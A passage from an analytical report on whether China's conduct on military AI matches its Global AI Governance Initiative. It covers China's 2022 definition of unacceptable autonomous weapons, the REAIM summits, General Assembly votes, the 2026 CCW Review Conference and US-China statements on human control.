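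WAICO cannot compete with the UN on military AI because its own agreement excludes the subject. Fu promoted WAICO in a Security Council debate on AI and international security, but he could not offer it as a place to work out what prudence in military AI requires. For that, China still depends on the General Assembly and the CCW, where it was already negotiating before the Initiative.

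## Has China's conduct on military AI matched the Initiative?

No public evidence shows that China has breached the Initiative's sentence on military AI, but almost no conduct could breach it, so China deserves little credit for this. Since 2023 China has repeated its call for prudence in several forums. It has also declined to endorse two international declarations on military AI, abstained on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly and continued to build AI into its armed forces.

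### What China means by human control

Chinese officials regularly say that weapons should remain under human control. They came closest to defining this in July 2022, fifteen months before the Initiative, in a paper for the CCW. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

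- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control at any point in its task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop it once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

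China suggested a legal ban on weapons that have all five traits, modelled on the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. It left the list of traits open to additions, but each addition would narrow the ban, because a weapon must have every trait to be covered.

Suppose an attack drone carries a warhead, searches an area for enemy soldiers, chooses whom to attack and improves its methods as it flies. Its operator approves none of the strikes but can call the drone back. The drone would be regulated but not banned, because it lacks the third trait, being impossible to stop. Even without the recall function, the ban would not cover the drone if it could distinguish soldiers from civilians, because it would then lack the fourth trait, killing indiscriminately.

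China's conditions for acceptable weapons are stricter than its ban suggests. It wrote that these weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control and comply with international humanitarian law, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The drone with a recall function might qualify as long as its radio link works, but if the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer suspend it. The drone without a recall function fits neither category because it lacks a trait required for the ban to apply and fails a condition for acceptable use. China did not explain what should happen to such weapons.

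On this account, human control can mean that a person is able to interrupt a weapon but need not approve each attack. Other governments want more control than this, and some argue that humanitarian law requires "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply that a person makes decisions constantly and analytically. By 2025, most states in the CCW talks had settled on a looser phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

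China's proposed ban would restrict armies very little. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed indiscriminately, since it could kill their own troops. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. China also left the details of regulating acceptable weapons to each government, "based on their own national situation". Still, the proposal committed China to the principle of a legally binding ban, which Russia and the United States have resisted.

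### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the main diplomatic forum on military AI outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started them, and each summit has produced a non-binding document for governments to endorse. China endorsed only the first, the Call to Action of February 2023, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

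| Summit | Document | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No |

China's only endorsement came eight months before the Initiative, and both of its refusals came afterwards, when it was already asking all major countries to be prudent. But the Initiative did not commit China to signing declarations drafted by others, and it favoured talks within the UN framework. China could therefore prefer the General Assembly without contradicting the Initiative, though the two governments that started REAIM also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

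China did send a delegation to the 2026 summit, led by Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Arms Control Department, who presented a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". According to the Chinese account translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li called prudence and responsibility a "bottom line" and urged countries to abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He also said that China would advance "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, while staying out of an AI arms race and keeping its policy transparent.

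The account gives no official reason for China's refusal to endorse the Pathways. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, suggested several reasons in a commentary summarised by Geopolitechs. Jin argued that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague, that the document did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had developed military AI early, and that it could entrench Western technological dominance. He added that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems.

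These are a journalist's explanations, not a statement of government policy. The complaint about vagueness is awkward for Beijing because the Initiative's call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" is at least as vague. The desire to catch up is a more plausible motive, but it would give China a reason to avoid precise commitments in any forum, including the UN.

### Votes in the General Assembly

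On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI and weapons. The table gives the total votes for, against and abstaining, in that order, from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | Subject | Total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58 | AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Almost certainly in favour | Against |
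| 80/23 | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118–9–44 | Abstained, by inference | Against |
| 80/57 | Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |

The UN's summary names China only for its abstention on autonomous weapons. The UN named every state that opposed the military AI resolution or abstained, and China was not among them, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. It seems unlikely that China did not vote, since it had sent the UN its views on the subject that April. China was also not among the nine states that opposed the resolution on nuclear command. The summary does not name the states that abstained, but RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed that resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

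China appears to have supported resolution 80/58, which required the least of it. The Assembly arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva for governments to discuss the opportunities and risks of military AI, and China took part in them in June 2026. Voting for more discussion fits the Initiative well, but it placed no limits on the Chinese military.

The other two resolutions went further. In 80/23, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that nuclear powers use to command and communicate with their weapons. This covers more than the final decision to launch, which may explain why China did not support the resolution even though it had already accepted human control over that decision. RSIS's simpler explanation is that the nuclear powers as a group do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

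In resolution 80/57, the General Assembly asked the members of the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". States voted separately on parts of the text, and the paragraph containing this request drew the most votes against. It passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The totals do not show how China voted on the paragraph, so the reference to negotiations is only a possible reason China abstained on the whole resolution.

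China had also abstained on the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, two months after Xi announced the Initiative. Its position has therefore changed little, whereas the United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one.

### The CCW Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue work on autonomous weapons for two more years. States are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported.

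Most states had wanted a stronger text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations, and António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By 2 a.m. on the final day, the plan was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

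Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral. He blames Russia and, to a lesser extent, the United States, and does not mention China. This omission is some evidence that China did not lead the opposition, but poor evidence that it supported the majority, because the decisive bargaining took place in private and a government that disliked the proposal could let Russia object.

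China's earlier positions put it somewhere between the two camps. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons unable to comply with humanitarian law and restrict the rest. China's 2022 proposal has the same structure and contains the words "prohibit" and "regulate", close to the wording Russia rejected in 2026. But a weapon can break humanitarian law without having all five traits China lists, so China's ban would cover far fewer weapons.

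China also wanted to keep the talks narrow. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most governments wanted to drop the word, arguing that it could create a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy property. That September, 42 members of the CCW said they were ready to move towards negotiations. China did not join them, although France and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, did.

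The new mandate suits China's 2022 position fairly well. An instrument could still include a ban as narrow as the one China proposed, and China, like every other member, keeps a veto over anything broader.

### Agreements with the United States

The clearest limit China has accepted concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. According to the White House's account, they also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", almost exactly the phrase China had used in 2021. China had persuaded the United States, the other "major country" most readers had in mind, to repeat its wording, which was a diplomatic success of sorts.

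The Lima statement is more specific than the Initiative because it names a decision that a machine must not make, the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does not cover conventional weapons, and AI could still influence a nuclear decision by sorting warning data or recommending a response, even if a person formally decides. The statement also gave neither government a right to inspect the other's systems.

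Xi and Donald Trump returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

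The version that requires a human to take part in every military decision would rule out the hypothetical drone that chooses its own targets. Under the other version, a human must only help launch a major operation, so a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of individual attacks to machines.

The Chinese account does not show which version Xi accepted. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military use, and it presents this as Xi's own remark, separate from the points both sides agreed on. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The Shenzhen agreement is therefore best treated as an American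 description of a conversation until Beijing confirms its military content.

### The Chinese armed forces

While its diplomats have called for prudence, China has been open about its aim of building AI into its armed forces. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Li promised to advance intelligentization at a summit on responsible military AI, which shows that the policy has continued since the Initiative.

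Researchers at Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, target-recognition software and tools for predicting when equipment would need repairs. Reuters reported that in February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle, powered by the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, that could carry out combat-support missions on its own.

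This evidence shows that China is seriously pursuing military AI, but it does not show recklessness. The contracts are older than the Initiative, and many of the uses are mundane, such as self-driving support vehicles, which do not necessarily choose whom to attack. To judge whether the Chinese military is prudent, an outsider would need to know how it tests its systems, when operators can override them and what happens after a failure. Li promised transparency about policy, but the published account of his remarks contains none of these details.

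China's defenders can reply that the Initiative never asked states to stop researching, developing or applying military AI. Its request concerns the attitude with which they do so, which assumes that they will continue. China made the same assumption in its 2022 working paper, which called for a balance between "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns" and warned that general bans could weaken countries' defences. The paper even described lethal autonomous weapons as a possible "tool to maintain national security".

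This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. The promise to avoid an arms race is less convincing, because Li said in the same passage that China would advance intelligentization "in accordance with global trends in military transformation". A country that adjusts its weapons to what other armies are doing is taking part in the process that produces arms races, whatever it intends. China could reasonably say that it is keeping up and not seeking superiority, but its rivals could say the same, and outsiders can struggle for years to tell the two aims apart.

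### Breach and vagueness

A government would clearly breach the Initiative's call for prudence in military AI if its army sent an untested weapon into a crowded city, knowing that it often mistook civilians for soldiers. No public evidence shows China doing anything similar.

Most of the conduct critics might cite falls well short of such a case. China did not promise to endorse the REAIM documents or to vote for particular resolutions. Its abstention on autonomous weapons fits poorly with its support for UN-led governance, but that support comes from a different part of the Initiative, which mentions only discussions. China can arm itself with AI without contradicting the text as long as it does so carefully, and the Initiative does not define what care requires.

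Even a precise rule would be hard to enforce. The only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be software that no foreign inspector can see. Jin similarly argued in his commentary that the secrecy of military AI makes any international rules very hard to verify. A precise rule would still be easier to check than an attitude, because investigators could examine a captured weapon for the means of suspension that China asked for in 2021.

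The United States, the other obvious "major country", has recently been more hostile to international rules than China. It opposed all three of the Assembly's 2025 resolutions, including one on military AI, although it had supported a similar text a year earlier. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US explanation that the new military AI resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States also stayed away from the June 2026 talks in Geneva.

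American forces have also used military AI in a major war. Klare reports that the Maven Smart System helped them identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Whether they used it prudently depends on how carefully people checked its suggestions, and the Initiative sets no standard for how much checking is enough. This would make it hard for China to criticise the use of Maven under the Initiative, just as it makes it hard for anyone to use the text against China. Washington also never accepted the Initiative, so Beijing could not accuse it of breaking a promise.
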